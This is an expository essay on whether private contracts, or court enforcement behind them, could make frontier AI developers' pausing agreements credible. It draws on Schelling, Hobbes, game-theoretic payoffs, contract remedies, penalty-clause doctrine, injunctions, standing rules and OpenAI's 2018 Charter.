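# Legal contracts as commitment devices: their limits, and what government enforcement adds

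## What makes a promise of restraint credible

A contract is an agreement whose breach gives a party a remedy in court. Most contracts govern an exchange, such as money for wheat or wages for work, but some hold a person or a firm to a decision. If a firm agrees not to do something and must pay if it does it anyway, others have a reason to believe that it will refrain. Such a contract is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that penalizes or prevents departing from a plan.

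Contracts of this kind matter most among rivals who would all gain from holding back together but would each lose by holding back alone. The main present-day case is the race among frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. If some of them wanted a pausing agreement, under which competing developers stop or slow development on stated conditions, each would need reason to believe that the others would keep to it. Whether a private contract could provide that reason, or only a government could, depends on fairly old questions about how courts treat promises.

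### Commitment devices, pledges and contracts

The standard example of a commitment device comes from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without giving in to them, so he has his men tie him to the mast. Most devices are weaker than this. *Compensating Commitments* (Abramowicz and Ayers, 2010) describes the more usual kind, in which a person arranges to suffer a penalty if he yields to temptation. In some weight-loss programmes, for example, clients who miss their goal forfeit money to the organisation they most dislike. They can still give in, but they are less likely to. In the paper's invented example, a dieter has a 10% chance of losing thirty pounds unaided and a 40% chance with $10,000 at stake, so even with the money at stake he is more likely to fail than succeed. A contract works in the same way, since a company that has signed one can still break it and pay.

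A precommitment is a commitment made before others act, so that they can rely on it. Abramowicz and Ayers drop the prefix as redundant, since every commitment concerns the future, while the social theorist Jon Elster used "precommitment" for self-binding in general. A separate word for early commitments is useful when discussing rivals, because a developer that binds itself after its competitors have started to race is probably too late to influence them.

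A promise is credible if the promisor will have reason to keep it when the time comes. Sincerity is not enough, because a developer may sincerely promise to slow down and find a year later that it would gain by breaking the promise. Moral obligation does not settle the matter either. *Contract Law* (Craswell 1998), a survey of general theories of the field, reports philosophical accounts on which a promise binds because a free agent chose to make it, or because others have changed their behaviour in reliance on it. Those accounts may well be right, but a rival deciding whether to stop work will still want to know what the promisor stands to lose.

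Many promises of restraint are pledges, which are public statements of intended restraint that give no identified party a contractual right to sue. For example, a company makes a pledge when it announces on its website that it will halt work on a dangerous product. If it changes its mind, it may be embarrassed and lose some customers or staff, but no competitor can sue it for breach of contract. A competitor could sue only if the company had signed a valid contract with it.

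### Why anyone would want to be sued

Being open to lawsuits looks like a liability once a suit arrives, but a company must accept it to do business at all. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) observes that textbooks list two legal privileges of corporations, the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. "Who wants to be sued!" Schelling asks, and he answers that anyone does who hopes to borrow money, enter a contract or do business with a person who might come to harm by it. A lender parts with money because a court will help to get it back, so a borrower whom nobody could sue would have more freedom but would not get the loan.

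Schelling argues more broadly that the power to constrain someone else may depend on the power to bind oneself. He imagines a man to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is useless, because the seller knows what the house is worth to him. But suppose the man makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him. His claim has become true, and he can prove it by showing the seller the bet. Schelling admits that the example is artificial. He says that whether a buyer can find such a device depends on who the parties are, where they live and what legal arrangements apply to them, including whether bets are enforceable there. Even a clever negotiator therefore depends partly on local institutions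 to be able to commit himself.

The buyer's bet works against the seller, so the seller must have no power to cancel it. A promise of restraint is different because the party who receives it wants it kept. Schelling defines a promise, roughly, as a commitment that the other party can choose to enforce or release, and he thinks one is needed whenever an agreement leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. In one of his examples, a kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to free his prisoner, who would gladly swear never to identify him. Both would be better off if the oath were binding, but neither can find a way to make it binding.

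Craswell makes the same point with a commercial example. Without binding promises, people can trade only the wheat they have, but with them they can also trade wheat to arrive on September 1, a new good that is useful because the buyer can plan around it. In most of the economic literature he surveys, binding promises are valuable because they make the other party willing to rely on them, including by performing first. Craswell notes that if courts excused promisors whenever performance had become inefficient, promisees would bear more of the risk and would rely less. A promise of restraint is unusually sensitive to this, because a developer is likely to want most to be free of it, say because a breakthrough is within reach, just when its competitors most need it to hold.

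### Hobbes on covenants without a sword

Schelling took the courts for granted, whereas Thomas Hobbes asked what promises are worth without them. Hobbes (1651), in *Of Man*, the first part of *Leviathan*, defines a contract as a mutual transfer of rights. If both sides hand over their goods at once, neither has to trust the other. Trust becomes necessary in what he calls a covenant, where at least one side is to perform later. Whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy", because he has no assurance that the other will follow. Words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger without the fear of some coercive power, or, as Hobbes writes in the second part, *Of Common-Wealth*, "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". He concludes that where no common power stands over the parties, any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant of mutual trust. Where such a power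 exists, the suspicion is no longer reasonable, and the party due to perform first must do so.

Hobbes looked for substitutes for enforcement. One is pride in keeping one's word, which he thought too rare to count on, especially among people pursuing wealth or command. Another is the fear of God, which the parties can invoke by swearing an oath. The chapter of *Leviathan* entitled *Of Other Laws of Nature* also answers a "fool" who holds that breaking a covenant is reasonable whenever it benefits him. Hobbes replies that nobody survives without confederates, and that others would accept a known covenant-breaker only by mistake, which he cannot sensibly rely on. But Hobbes limits this reply to cases where one side has already performed or some power can compel performance, so it does not cover two rivals who have only exchanged promises with no such power over them.

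Hobbes's claim that promises don't bind without force behind them is too strong as a universal rule. Craswell lists mechanisms that work without official sanctions, such as trade-association tribunals and the threat to take one's business elsewhere, and repeated dealing can sustain many promises. Hobbes's claim is much harder to rebut for a single promise between rivals with a great deal at stake. His remedy also needs adapting, since AI developers already live under governments whose courts can enforce promises. The open questions are whether courts will enforce a promise of restraint, how often, and how severely.

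### Two developers and a contract

To put numbers on these quantities, suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once whether to restrain or race, without seeing the other's choice. If both restrain, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The numbers are only illustrative. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
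| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the two promise each other to restrain, but nothing enforces the promises. The numbers in the table stay the same, so the result does too. Even if A believed that B was sincere, A would still do better by racing. Schelling analyses a game with the same structure and adds that the order of moves matters. If the players move in turn, it is enough that the second mover can make an enforceable promise, because the other can then safely go first. If they move at the same time, both must be able to make one.

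Suppose that A and B sign a contract that requires a developer that races to pay the other damages D. Let q be the probability that a breach is discovered, the victim proves it and the damages are paid. A developer that breaks the contract then expects to pay qD. If both break it, each expects to pay the other qD, so the expected payments cancel.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | qD, 5 − qD |
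| A races | 5 − qD, qD | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A now gets 3 by restraining and 5 − qD by racing, so restraint is better when qD is greater than 2. If B races, A gets qD by restraining and 1 by racing, so restraint is better when qD is greater than 1. Any value above 2 satisfies both conditions. The result is therefore:

**restraint is best, whatever the other developer does, when qD > 2.**

Neither developer then has to trust the other or guess at its plans. Hobbes stated the core idea when he wrote that the punishment must exceed the benefit people expect from breaking their covenant. Here that benefit is 2, the difference between the payoffs from racing alone and restraining together. The algebra adds the probability q to Hobbes's condition. With q = 0.25, D must exceed 8, four times the gain from cheating and more than a developer can earn in any outcome of the original game.

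A weak contract can still leave one or both developers racing. If qD is below 1, both race as before. If qD is between 1 and 2, say 1.5, a developer still prefers to race against a restrained rival, because 3.5 beats 3, but prefers to hold back against a racing one, because collecting 1.5 beats racing for 1. One developer can therefore race and pay damages while the other holds back and collects them. The damages then become the price of a licence to race, which is presumably not what the parties intended.

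The threshold also rises with the prize. If racing alone were worth 50 instead of 5, qD would have to exceed 47, and at q = 0.25 the damages would have to exceed 188. This is the main reason to doubt that ordinary contract remedies can restrain a race whose participants expect an enormous reward for winning. The example also assumes that the developers care only about average outcomes, so that a one-in-four chance of paying 8 weighs the same as a certain payment of 2. It includes no third developer outside the agreement, and the game is played only once.

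### What lies behind q and D

The value of 0.25 for q does not require pessimistic assumptions. If seven in ten breaches come to light, the victim can prove six in ten of those, and the breaker pays in six in ten of the cases the victim wins, multiplying the three rates gives about 0.25.

Each of those steps can fail. Schelling points out that some promises are impossible to police because nobody can observe whether they were kept, as when a voter sells his vote in a secret ballot. A competitor may know that a developer has resumed work but be unable to prove it to a judge. Courts also hear claims only from certain people, so when a breach harms the whole public, there may be nobody who can sue, or only one business partner who is reluctant to. And a judgment is worth no more than the loser can pay. Schelling gives a contractor with no assets as an example of someone who cannot make a believable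 promise.

D is uncertain as well. The parties can write 8 or 188 into their contract, but a judge decides what the party that breaks it owes, and may award something closer to the loss the victim can prove. The parties can also remove D altogether. Schelling warns that contractual commitments are often weaker than they look, because whoever holds the right to payment may sell it back. In the story of the house, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet. Two developers who both no longer want restraint can agree to cancel their contract without paying anyone.

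Finally, the law may not allow the deal. Governments have long discouraged certain activities by refusing to enforce contracts for them. Schelling's examples include gambling debts, liquor deliveries during Prohibition and contracts in restraint of trade. If two competitors agree to hold back a product, a court may treat their agreement much like a price-fixing deal, in which case q is zero and the size of D makes no difference.

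## What courts add to a promise, and what they award when it is broken

Two developers could draft a pausing agreement without any help from the state. They could hire an auditor to check on both of them and name an arbitrator to settle disputes. The trouble would start if one of them locked the auditor out, ignored the arbitrator and kept its money. A court can deal with this because it has four powers that the parties cannot give themselves:

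- It can compel evidence, by ordering a company to hand over documents and its employees to testify under oath.
- It can give a judgment that binds the loser whether or not the loser accepts it.
- It can have officials seize the loser's bank balances and property if the loser does not pay.
- It can punish anyone who defies its orders for contempt of court, with fines that grow by the day or with prison.

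The first three powers raise q, the probability that a breach ends in payment. Contempt matters most when a judge orders a party to stop doing something.

### Evidence from firms

Much of the evidence on whether better courts change what firms will agree to comes from ordinary trade. In *Courts and Relational Contracts*, Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff (2002) surveyed 1,471 private manufacturers in Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Russia and Ukraine, where governments were still building commercial courts after central planning. About two-thirds of the managers said they could use the courts to enforce a contract with a trading partner. The researchers also measured how much of the bill each firm let its customers pay after delivery, since a seller who delivers first is trusting the buyer to pay.

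Managers who believed in the courts let customers pay a larger share of the bill late, by about 5 percentage points. The difference was almost 17 points in relationships no more than two months old, but small and not statistically significant in those older than a year. Among managers who doubted the courts, 22% said they would reject an unknown supplier that undercut their present one by 10%, compared with 14% of those who believed in the courts. For goods made to order, where a bad supplier does more damage, the figures were 33% and 21%. Courts therefore seem to matter most between parties that have not dealt with each other before. Rival developers are probably more like new trading partners than old ones, because they have little business with each other to lose.

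The survey's main weakness is that beliefs about courts were not randomly assigned, so a trusting manager might both think well of judges and give generous credit. Johnson and colleagues tested a related worry, that managers who believed in the courts were simply more trustworthy, and found that these managers got no more credit from their own suppliers than other managers did. But when they analyzed each country separately, the effect of courts on credit was significant only in Slovakia.

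A cleaner comparison comes from India, which amended its Code of Civil Procedure in 2002 to speed up civil suits. Some states had already adopted parts of the reform, so procedure changed more in some states than in others. *Does Judicial Quality Shape Economic Activity?* (Chemin 2007) used this difference to compare some 520,000 small informal firms before and after the reform. Each additional amendment that simplified or shortened procedure reduced the backlog by 676 cases per judge, about 35% of the workload, and lowered a firm's probability of suffering a breach of contract by 12%. These figures come from a working paper. The published version, *Does Court Speed Shape Economic Activity?* (Chemin 2012), also reports fewer breaches, more investment and easier access to finance. Rao's *Judicial Capacity Increases Firm Growth Through Credit Access* likewise found that when Indian trial courts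 had fewer vacant judgeships, local firms produced more and earned higher profits, because banks could enforce their loans and so lent more.

Chemin's explanation for the fall in breaches is partly that a distant punishment deters less than a prompt one. Even if payment is certain, damages of 3 payable in five years are worth about 1.9 today to a developer that discounts the future at 10% a year, which is less than the 2 it gains by racing. Interest on the award can make up for some of the delay, but a developer that expects to have won the race by then may care little about the damages.

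The studies show that courts affect whether businesses pay their bills and trust strangers, but none of these firms faced a temptation as strong as that of a technology race. The studies are therefore weak evidence that a court could restrain a developer that stood to gain enormously from winning one.

### When courts enforce only some of the time

Kovrijnykh's *Debt Contracts with Partial Commitment* (2013) shows that an increase in enforcement can do harm. In the model, a lender and a borrower deal with each other indefinitely, and the borrower can take the proceeds and leave in any period. The lender offers a long-term contract, but in each period the contract is void with some probability, and the lender can then invest whatever it likes and propose new terms.

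If the contract never binds the lender, the lender and borrower cooperate only because they fear what they would lose if the relationship broke down. A higher probability of enforcement helps by making the lender's promises more credible. But it does so even after the lender has cheated, which makes it easier for the lender to strike another profitable deal. The lender therefore has less to lose by cheating. In Kovrijnykh's numerical examples, welfare falls at first as enforcement becomes more likely and begins to recover only when enforcement is fairly likely, so below that level the parties would do better with no enforcement at all.

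This result depends on a long relationship in which cheating hurts the cheater even without a court. It does not apply to two developers who play the game once and would both race without a contract, because they have no cooperation for weak courts to undermine. It could apply to developers who already hold back because they expect a breach to end all cooperation between them. If a cheater could pay a modest settlement and sign a new pausing agreement the following year, cheating would seem less risky.

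### Expectation damages

If a developer sues and wins, a court in a common-law country such as the United States or England will normally award expectation damages, which is enough money to put the developer in the position it would have been in if the contract had been performed. This is a default rule in Craswell's sense, meaning that it applies unless the contract provides otherwise.

In the game from the previous section, a breach leaves the victim with 0 instead of 3, so D = 3. Since qD has to exceed 2:

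**expectation damages deter the lone racer only if q > 2/3.**

If q is 0.25, as before, the breaker expects to pay 0.75, and both developers race as if they had signed nothing. Even with a small prize, courts must catch and collect on more than two-thirds of breaches before ordinary damages lead both developers to hold back.

Even D = 3 is a high estimate of what the victim would recover, because courts award only losses that the victim can prove with reasonable certainty. A wheat seller can use the market price to prove its loss, but a developer that paused would have to show what it would have earned from products that nobody has built yet, and a judge may well dismiss the figure as guesswork. However, having more signatories would increase the total damages, because each could claim for its own loss.

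### Efficient breach

Now suppose that the lone racer's prize is 10 instead of 5, and that courts catch every breach and collect every award. The racer pays its rival 3 and keeps 7, which is 4 more than it would get by restraining itself. The rival is no worse off, because 3 is what it would have had if both had kept the agreement.

Economists who study law call this an efficient breach, and many of them see nothing wrong with it. In their usual example, a factory agrees to sell a machine for $100 to a buyer who values it at $120, then someone else offers $150. If the factory takes the higher offer and pays the first buyer $20 for the lost bargain, it ends up with $130, the first buyer is no worse off, and the machine goes to the person who values it most. A court that forced the factory to deliver to the first buyer would seem to waste $30 of value.

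The same logic applies to the developers' game. When damages are certain, a developer that races alone gains by breaking the contract only if its prize is greater than 6, the total the two would get if both showed restraint. Perfectly enforced expectation damages therefore stop breaches that would leave the pair worse off overall, while still allowing those that would make it better off.

Even in the machine example, critics fairly reply that legal fees and unprovable losses usually leave the victim short, and that the factory could have asked the first buyer to release it and shared the gain. A pause agreement has a worse problem, because breaking it can harm people who never signed it. If one developer racing alone imposes an expected harm of 20 on the public, the joint gain of 4 becomes a loss of 16, but the racer still owes only the 3 that its rival lost. Craswell notes that when a contract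 affects third parties, the rule the contracting parties would choose may not be the efficient one. Danger to the public is the main reason people give for wanting an AI pause, and expectation damages don't cover it.

### Penalty clauses

The parties could try to fix this by setting higher damages in the contract. If the prize is 10 and q is 0.25, damages above 28 would make racing unprofitable. But a term setting damages that high is likely to count as a penalty clause, which fixes a payment for breach out of proportion to the interest it protects.

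American courts generally follow the approach in section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. The parties may fix damages in advance only at an amount that is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. If the sum is unreasonably large, a court will refuse to enforce it and award ordinary damages instead. A developer that lost 3 and claimed 28 would probably recover about 3, if it could prove that loss.

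But the developers had a good reason for the larger sum. If only one in four people who break the contract ever pays, that person has to pay four times the loss for the average payment to equal the loss. Section 356 takes into account the "difficulty" of proving how much the victim lost, but not the chance that someone who breaks the contract gets away with it. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015), in *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*, remark that it is hard to give an internally consistent theory of the penalty doctrine. They take as given its practical effect, which is to cap the damages a court will enforce, even if both sides agreed to more.

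English law has become more permissive. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). Makdessi had sold Cavendish some of his shares in a business and promised not to compete. According to Litigation Letter's *Supreme Court curtails doctrine of penalty clauses*, if he broke that promise, Cavendish could withhold the instalments of the price it still owed him and buy his remaining shares at net asset value. The court upheld both terms.

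In its summary of the case, the UK Supreme Court explains that a term is a penalty if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the innocent party in having the promise kept. The judges found it unhelpful to ask whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss or was meant to deter. According to an account of the case on Mondaq, two of the judges thought courts should strongly presume that sophisticated parties of equal bargaining power are best placed to decide what should follow a breach. The court also treated the withheld instalments as an adjustment of the price that Makdessi had earned, so careful drafting can affect whether a term counts as a penalty.

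Two large developers with good lawyers would benefit from that presumption. Each could argue that its interest in the other's restraint goes well beyond lost sales, so an English court might uphold a figure some way above 3. It is much less clear that the court would uphold 28. The Estates Gazette reported the decision as holding that the innocent party has no proper interest in simply punishing the defaulter. A developer might also struggle to persuade a judge that danger to the public is part of its own legitimate interest.

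Courts in civil-law countries, by contrast, usually enforce agreed penalties by default. A French judge may reduce a penalty that is manifestly excessive. German courts have a similar power, but the German Commercial Code denies this relief to merchants who promised the penalty in the course of their business, who then have only more general protections such as good faith. D could therefore be higher under German law than under New York law.

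Where D has a ceiling, something else has to make up any shortfall in deterrence. In the model of Martimort and colleagues, the parties keep to a contract when the remedies for breach, plus the value of the future dealings it would destroy, outweigh the gain from breaking it. In the original game, with a q of 0.25, expectation damages fall 1.25 short of the gain from breach, so future cooperation would have to be worth more than 1.25 to each developer. Rivals who expect the race to have a single winner may not value future cooperation that much.

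### Orders to stop

A developer with enough at stake will race anyway and pay the damages. A court can instead order the developer to do what it promised, which is called specific performance, or to refrain from something, which is called an injunction. Common-law judges treat these orders as exceptional and grant them when money would be inadequate, as with the sale of a particular piece of land.

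Courts are especially reluctant to order people to carry on an activity. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket chain keep a loss-making branch open as its lease required, partly because the parties might have kept returning to court to argue over whether it was running the shop properly. Judges much more readily enforce negative covenants, which are promises not to do something. The classic case is *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), in which the opera singer Johanna Wagner had promised to sing at one London theatre and nowhere else. The judge forbade her to sing for the theatre's rival, although he could not make her sing at the theatre itself.

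A promise not to build a technology is a negative covenant, so the injunction is the best reason to think that a contract can hold a developer back. Under an injunction, the developer cannot buy the right to continue by paying its rival's losses, so the size of its expected gain no longer decides whether it continues. If it defies the order, the judge can set fines for contempt as high as needed to make it obey, and the rule against penalty clauses does not limit them. Stopping the work also protects the public, whose losses are not counted in damages.

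How much this helps depends on how quickly the order arrives. Let r be the probability that a court stops the racer before it gains anything, and let c be what a stopped racer loses in wasted spending and damages. In the version of the game with a prize of 50, if r is 0.9, a racer gets 3 − c nine times in ten and 50 one time in ten, so racing is worth less than restraint if c is above about 5.2. Damages alone, collected nine times in ten, would have to exceed 52. But if r is only 0.25, c must exceed 141, which is not much less than the 188 that damages alone would require at that rate.

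A full lawsuit often takes years, while a training run may last only a few months. A judgment in the second year can still forbid the developer to sell the model, but by then the model exists and the engineers know how to build another. To stop the run before it finishes, the victim needs a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can grant within days or weeks and that lasts until trial. In American federal courts, under *Winter v Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the applicant must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour the order. A contract clause stating that any breach will cause irreparable harm may help, but judges do not have to accept it.

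The applicant normally has to provide security as well, to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to have been wrong. Halting a leading developer for six months could cost it billions of dollars, so a smaller rival might be unable to put up the money even with an excellent case, although judges have some discretion over the amount. The applicant also has to know about a training run before it can seek an injunction against it.

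Supervision is less of a problem when the promise is simple. A judge can order a company not to train any model using more than a stated amount of computation, and the company will know what is forbidden. But an order not to pursue dangerous capabilities would be too vague to enforce through contempt. Pausing agreements are also likely to contain positive duties, such as maintaining security, admitting inspectors or completing safety tests before work resumes. The more of these duties an agreement contains, the more it resembles the supermarket's lease, because a judge would repeatedly have to decide whether the laboratory was performing them properly. Judges sometimes appoint an outside expert to monitor compliance, which reduces the court's burden but does not remove it.

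### Breakers who cannot pay

Someone who breaks a contract can lose no more money than they own. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analysed this limit for accidents. A judgment-proof party is one that cannot pay in full what it owes. Someone with $1 million who might cause $10 million of harm has only $1 million to lose, and so takes too little care and too many risks. Likewise, if a developer in the original game owns only 1.5, it can lose at most 1.5 by breaking its promise. This is less than the 2 it gains, so the contract fails to deter it even if every breach is detected and the court awards the full 3.

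A developer that breaks its promise and wins the race may be able to pay damages from its winnings, but one that loses may have spent everything on the attempt, and its rival would then have to claim alongside the other creditors. Breach is therefore most tempting to a developer already in trouble, since it keeps most of the gain if the gamble succeeds and leaves others with the loss if it fails. A company can also put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets, so a careful rival would insist on a guarantee from the parent company.

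How much a creditor recovers also depends on the courts. Ponticelli and Alencar, in *Court Enforcement, Bank Loans, and Firm Investment*, cite World Bank estimates for 2005, based on the opinions of local experts, that secured creditors could expect to recover 80.2% of what an insolvent firm owed them in the United States and 0.2% in Brazil. Secured creditors have a claim on particular assets, so they rank ahead of an ordinary victim of a broken contract.

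A creditor's legal rights are worth more where courts have time to enforce them. Brazil strengthened secured creditors' rights in 2005 with a new bankruptcy law, which applied nationwide but depended on local courts of uneven quality. To separate the effect of the courts from that of local prosperity, Ponticelli and Alencar used the fact that some courts must take cases from neighbouring municipalities too small to have their own. Where this burden was one standard deviation lighter, courts were 28.3% less congested. After the reform, secured loans per firm rose 5% more in these places, and output rose 2.3% more.

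The leading AI developers have substantial assets, but the damages needed to deter them from breaking a promise grow with what they stand to gain, and a large enough gain would require damages beyond what any company could pay. The harm to the public could be even larger. Statutory fines are also limited by what a company can pay. Imprisonment for contempt is not, but a judge can impose it only after someone has defied a court order.

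## Which promises courts will not enforce, and who may sue

A judge will award damages or an injunction only after finding that a contract exists and that the plaintiff has the right to sue on it. Many promises of restraint fail one of these tests, and for those q is zero.

### When a promise becomes a contract

Before enforcing a promise, even a serious one, common-law courts look for consideration, which is something the promisor asked for and got in exchange. In *Dougherty v Salt* (1919), a woman had given her eight-year-old nephew a note promising him $3,000. The printed form stated that she had received value for it, but the boy had given her nothing, so New York's highest court treated the note as an unenforceable promise of a gift.

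Two developers who promise each other to pause meet the consideration requirement, because each promise is consideration for the other. A developer that only publishes a pledge asks for nothing in return, so its pledge is legally much like the aunt's note.

Reliance can sometimes take the place of consideration. In *Ricketts v Scothorn* (1898), a grandfather gave his granddaughter a note for $2,000 so that she would not have to work, and she gave up her job as a bookkeeper. The Supreme Court of Nebraska made his estate pay. The modern rule, section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, covers a promise that others act on, as the promisor should reasonably have expected, if injustice can be avoided only by enforcing it. The judge may limit the remedy "as justice requires".

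A developer that slowed down after its rival publicly pledged to do the same could try this argument. It would have to show that the pledge was a clear promise, not just a description of current plans, and that the pledge caused it to slow down. It would also have to explain why a company with a large legal department relied on a competitor's public statement instead of asking for a contract. Most judges would probably find that explanation hard to accept.

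Courts enforce promises to charities more readily than other promises. Section 90 makes a promise to donate binding even if the charity cannot prove that it relied on the money, although some states still require proof. Drennan, in *Charitable Pledges*, finds that American courts almost always enforce such pledges, even when the donor never agreed to be legally bound and the charity gave nothing in return. By his count, about 95% of charities do not disclose on their pledge forms that courts can enforce the pledge.

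A promise must also be definite enough for a judge to tell whether the promisor has broken it and what the promisor owes. In *Varney v Ditmars* (1916), an architect had promised an employee a fair share of his profits on top of a salary. The New York Court of Appeals refused to enforce the promise of a profit share because it could not work out what share was fair.

Courts can enforce a contract that leaves some terms out. As Craswell points out, no real contract covers everything, and default rules fill the gaps. If a buyer and a seller of wheat forget to set a price, an American court can use a reasonable market price. It has no comparable source for the meaning of "dangerous capabilities" or "adequate safeguards". Craswell also describes default rules that lawmakers choose because the parties will not want to keep them, which pushes the parties to write their own terms. Refusing to enforce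 vague promises has a similar effect, because it gives developers who want a binding pause a reason to agree on an amount of computation and a date.

Courts will not enforce even a clear bargain if doing so would offend public policy. In *Bovard v American Horse Enterprises* (1988), the seller of a company that made drug paraphernalia sued the buyer for the unpaid price. Making the goods was not illegal when the two men signed, but a California appeal court refused to help the seller collect because the state had a clear policy against drug use.

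A pause intended to prevent disasters looks much more respectable than that, but it still restrains business. Several frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where a statute voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful trade. In *Ixchel Pharma v Biogen* (2020), the state's supreme court held that the statute voids a restraint between two businesses only if the restraint is unreasonable. A pausing agreement could therefore be enforceable under California contract law, but it would also have to survive antitrust law.

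### What a board can sign away

A company makes promises through its directors, who have fiduciary duties to act with care and loyalty in the interests of the company and its stockholders. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts largely decide how far directors may commit themselves in advance. The best-known ruling against such commitments is *Omnicare v NCS Healthcare* (2003).

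NCS, a struggling supplier of pharmacy services, had agreed to merge with Genesis. The agreement required the board to put the merger to a stockholder vote even if the directors changed their minds. It contained no "fiduciary out", a clause that lets directors withdraw if their duties require it. Two stockholders who together held most of the votes had also promised to vote in favour, so the merger was certain to pass. Before the vote, Omnicare offered the stockholders more than twice what Genesis had offered.

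The Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the arrangement was unenforceable, so Genesis lost the certainty it had bargained for. The majority reasoned that the directors owed the minority stockholders a continuing duty that they could not contract away, and that they therefore needed a fiduciary out.

The two dissenting judges thought the majority had misunderstood the board's position. The directors had searched for a buyer for a long time, Omnicare's earlier proposals had been to buy the assets in bankruptcy, and Genesis would have walked away from an uncertain deal. Like Schelling's borrower whom nobody can sue, a board that cannot promise certainty loses bidders who insist on it. Many corporate lawyers sided with the dissent, and Delaware's trial court has since read the ruling narrowly. In *OPENLANE* (2011), it declined to block a merger whose agreement had no fiduciary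 out and which stockholders had approved in writing the day after the signing.

*Omnicare* concerned a merger, on which stockholders have a statutory vote, so it does not make every pausing agreement void. Boards routinely sign ten-year supply contracts and loans that forbid further borrowing, and these bind later directors. An agreement to halt a company's main business indefinitely, with no way out, would be far more open to challenge. A cautious lawyer would probably add a fiduciary out to make the agreement safer in court. But this would make it less credible to the rival, because the developer could leave whenever its directors concluded that the pause was costing stockholders too much.

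Some developers' boards could more easily defend a costly pause. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. But under Delaware law only stockholders, not the public, can sue over how directors strike that balance, and in an unlisted company those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares.

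### Outsiders and intended beneficiaries

Standing is a person's legal right to bring a particular claim. The parties to a contract have standing to sue over a breach, but outsiders usually do not, even if the breach hurts them badly.

The main exception is for an outsider whom the parties meant to benefit. In *Lawrence v Fox* (1859), Holly lent Fox $300, and Fox promised to pay the money to Lawrence, because Holly owed Lawrence the same amount. When Fox failed to pay, New York's highest court let Lawrence sue him, even though the two had made no agreement with each other.

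Almost everyone might benefit from a pause in a dangerous technology, but when deciding who may sue, courts distinguish intended beneficiaries from incidental ones, who would just be better off if the parties kept their word. In *Martinez v Socoma Companies* (1974), three companies had taken money from the United States government and promised to train and employ some of the long-term unemployed in a poor district of Los Angeles. The companies broke their promise, and residents who might have got the jobs sued. The Supreme Court of California ruled against them, reasoning that the government had been pursuing a public purpose, that the residents benefited as members of the public, and that the contracts already provided for refunds to the government as a remedy.

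A person worried about AI has little hope of suing over an agreement between developers to pause, since even people who had narrowly missed a particular job could not sue. Since *Goonewardene v ADP* (2019), an outsider in California must show that the contract would in fact benefit him, that providing this benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that letting him sue would fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Two developers are unlikely to have expected that anyone in the world could sue them. They could also rule out such lawsuits in one sentence, as many commercial contracts do.

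Developers who wanted to be answerable to the public could instead give outsiders a way to enforce their agreement. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets outsiders enforce a term if the contract expressly gives them that right and identifies them by name, class or description. Alternatively, the developers could make a charity a party to the agreement and give it the job of suing. The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne has proposed a similar arrangement for charities, in which an outside party would have a contractual right to monitor and sue their managers.

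A charity that sued over a broken pause would have lost nothing itself, so a court might award it only nominal damages. The charity could instead ask the court to order that the promise be kept. In *Beswick v Beswick* (1967), a coal merchant transferred his business to his nephew, who promised to pay the merchant's widow £5 a week after the merchant died. The nephew made one payment and stopped. The widow could not sue in her own right, but she could sue on behalf of her husband's estate. Damages would have been nominal because the estate had lost almost nothing, so the House of Lords ordered the nephew to pay her what he had promised.

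### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a Charter in 2018 that addressed the danger of a race to build artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

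Suppose a rival reached this point and OpenAI kept competing. The rival gave nothing for the promise, so it would have to argue reliance, perhaps by showing that it had spent more on safety because it expected OpenAI to stop competing. It would then have to persuade a judge that the promise's terms were definite. Courts have no settled test of whether a project is value-aligned, and two laboratories could honestly disagree about whether either had a better-than-even chance.

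A promise is even harder to enforce if it leaves essential terms to be settled later. In *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v Schumacher* (1981), a lease allowed a shopkeeper to renew for five years at a rent that he and the landlord would agree on at renewal. The New York Court of Appeals refused to enforce the renewal because an agreement to agree on an essential term is not binding. A court could reach the same conclusion about OpenAI's promise to assist a competitor, since OpenAI made it without settling the terms.

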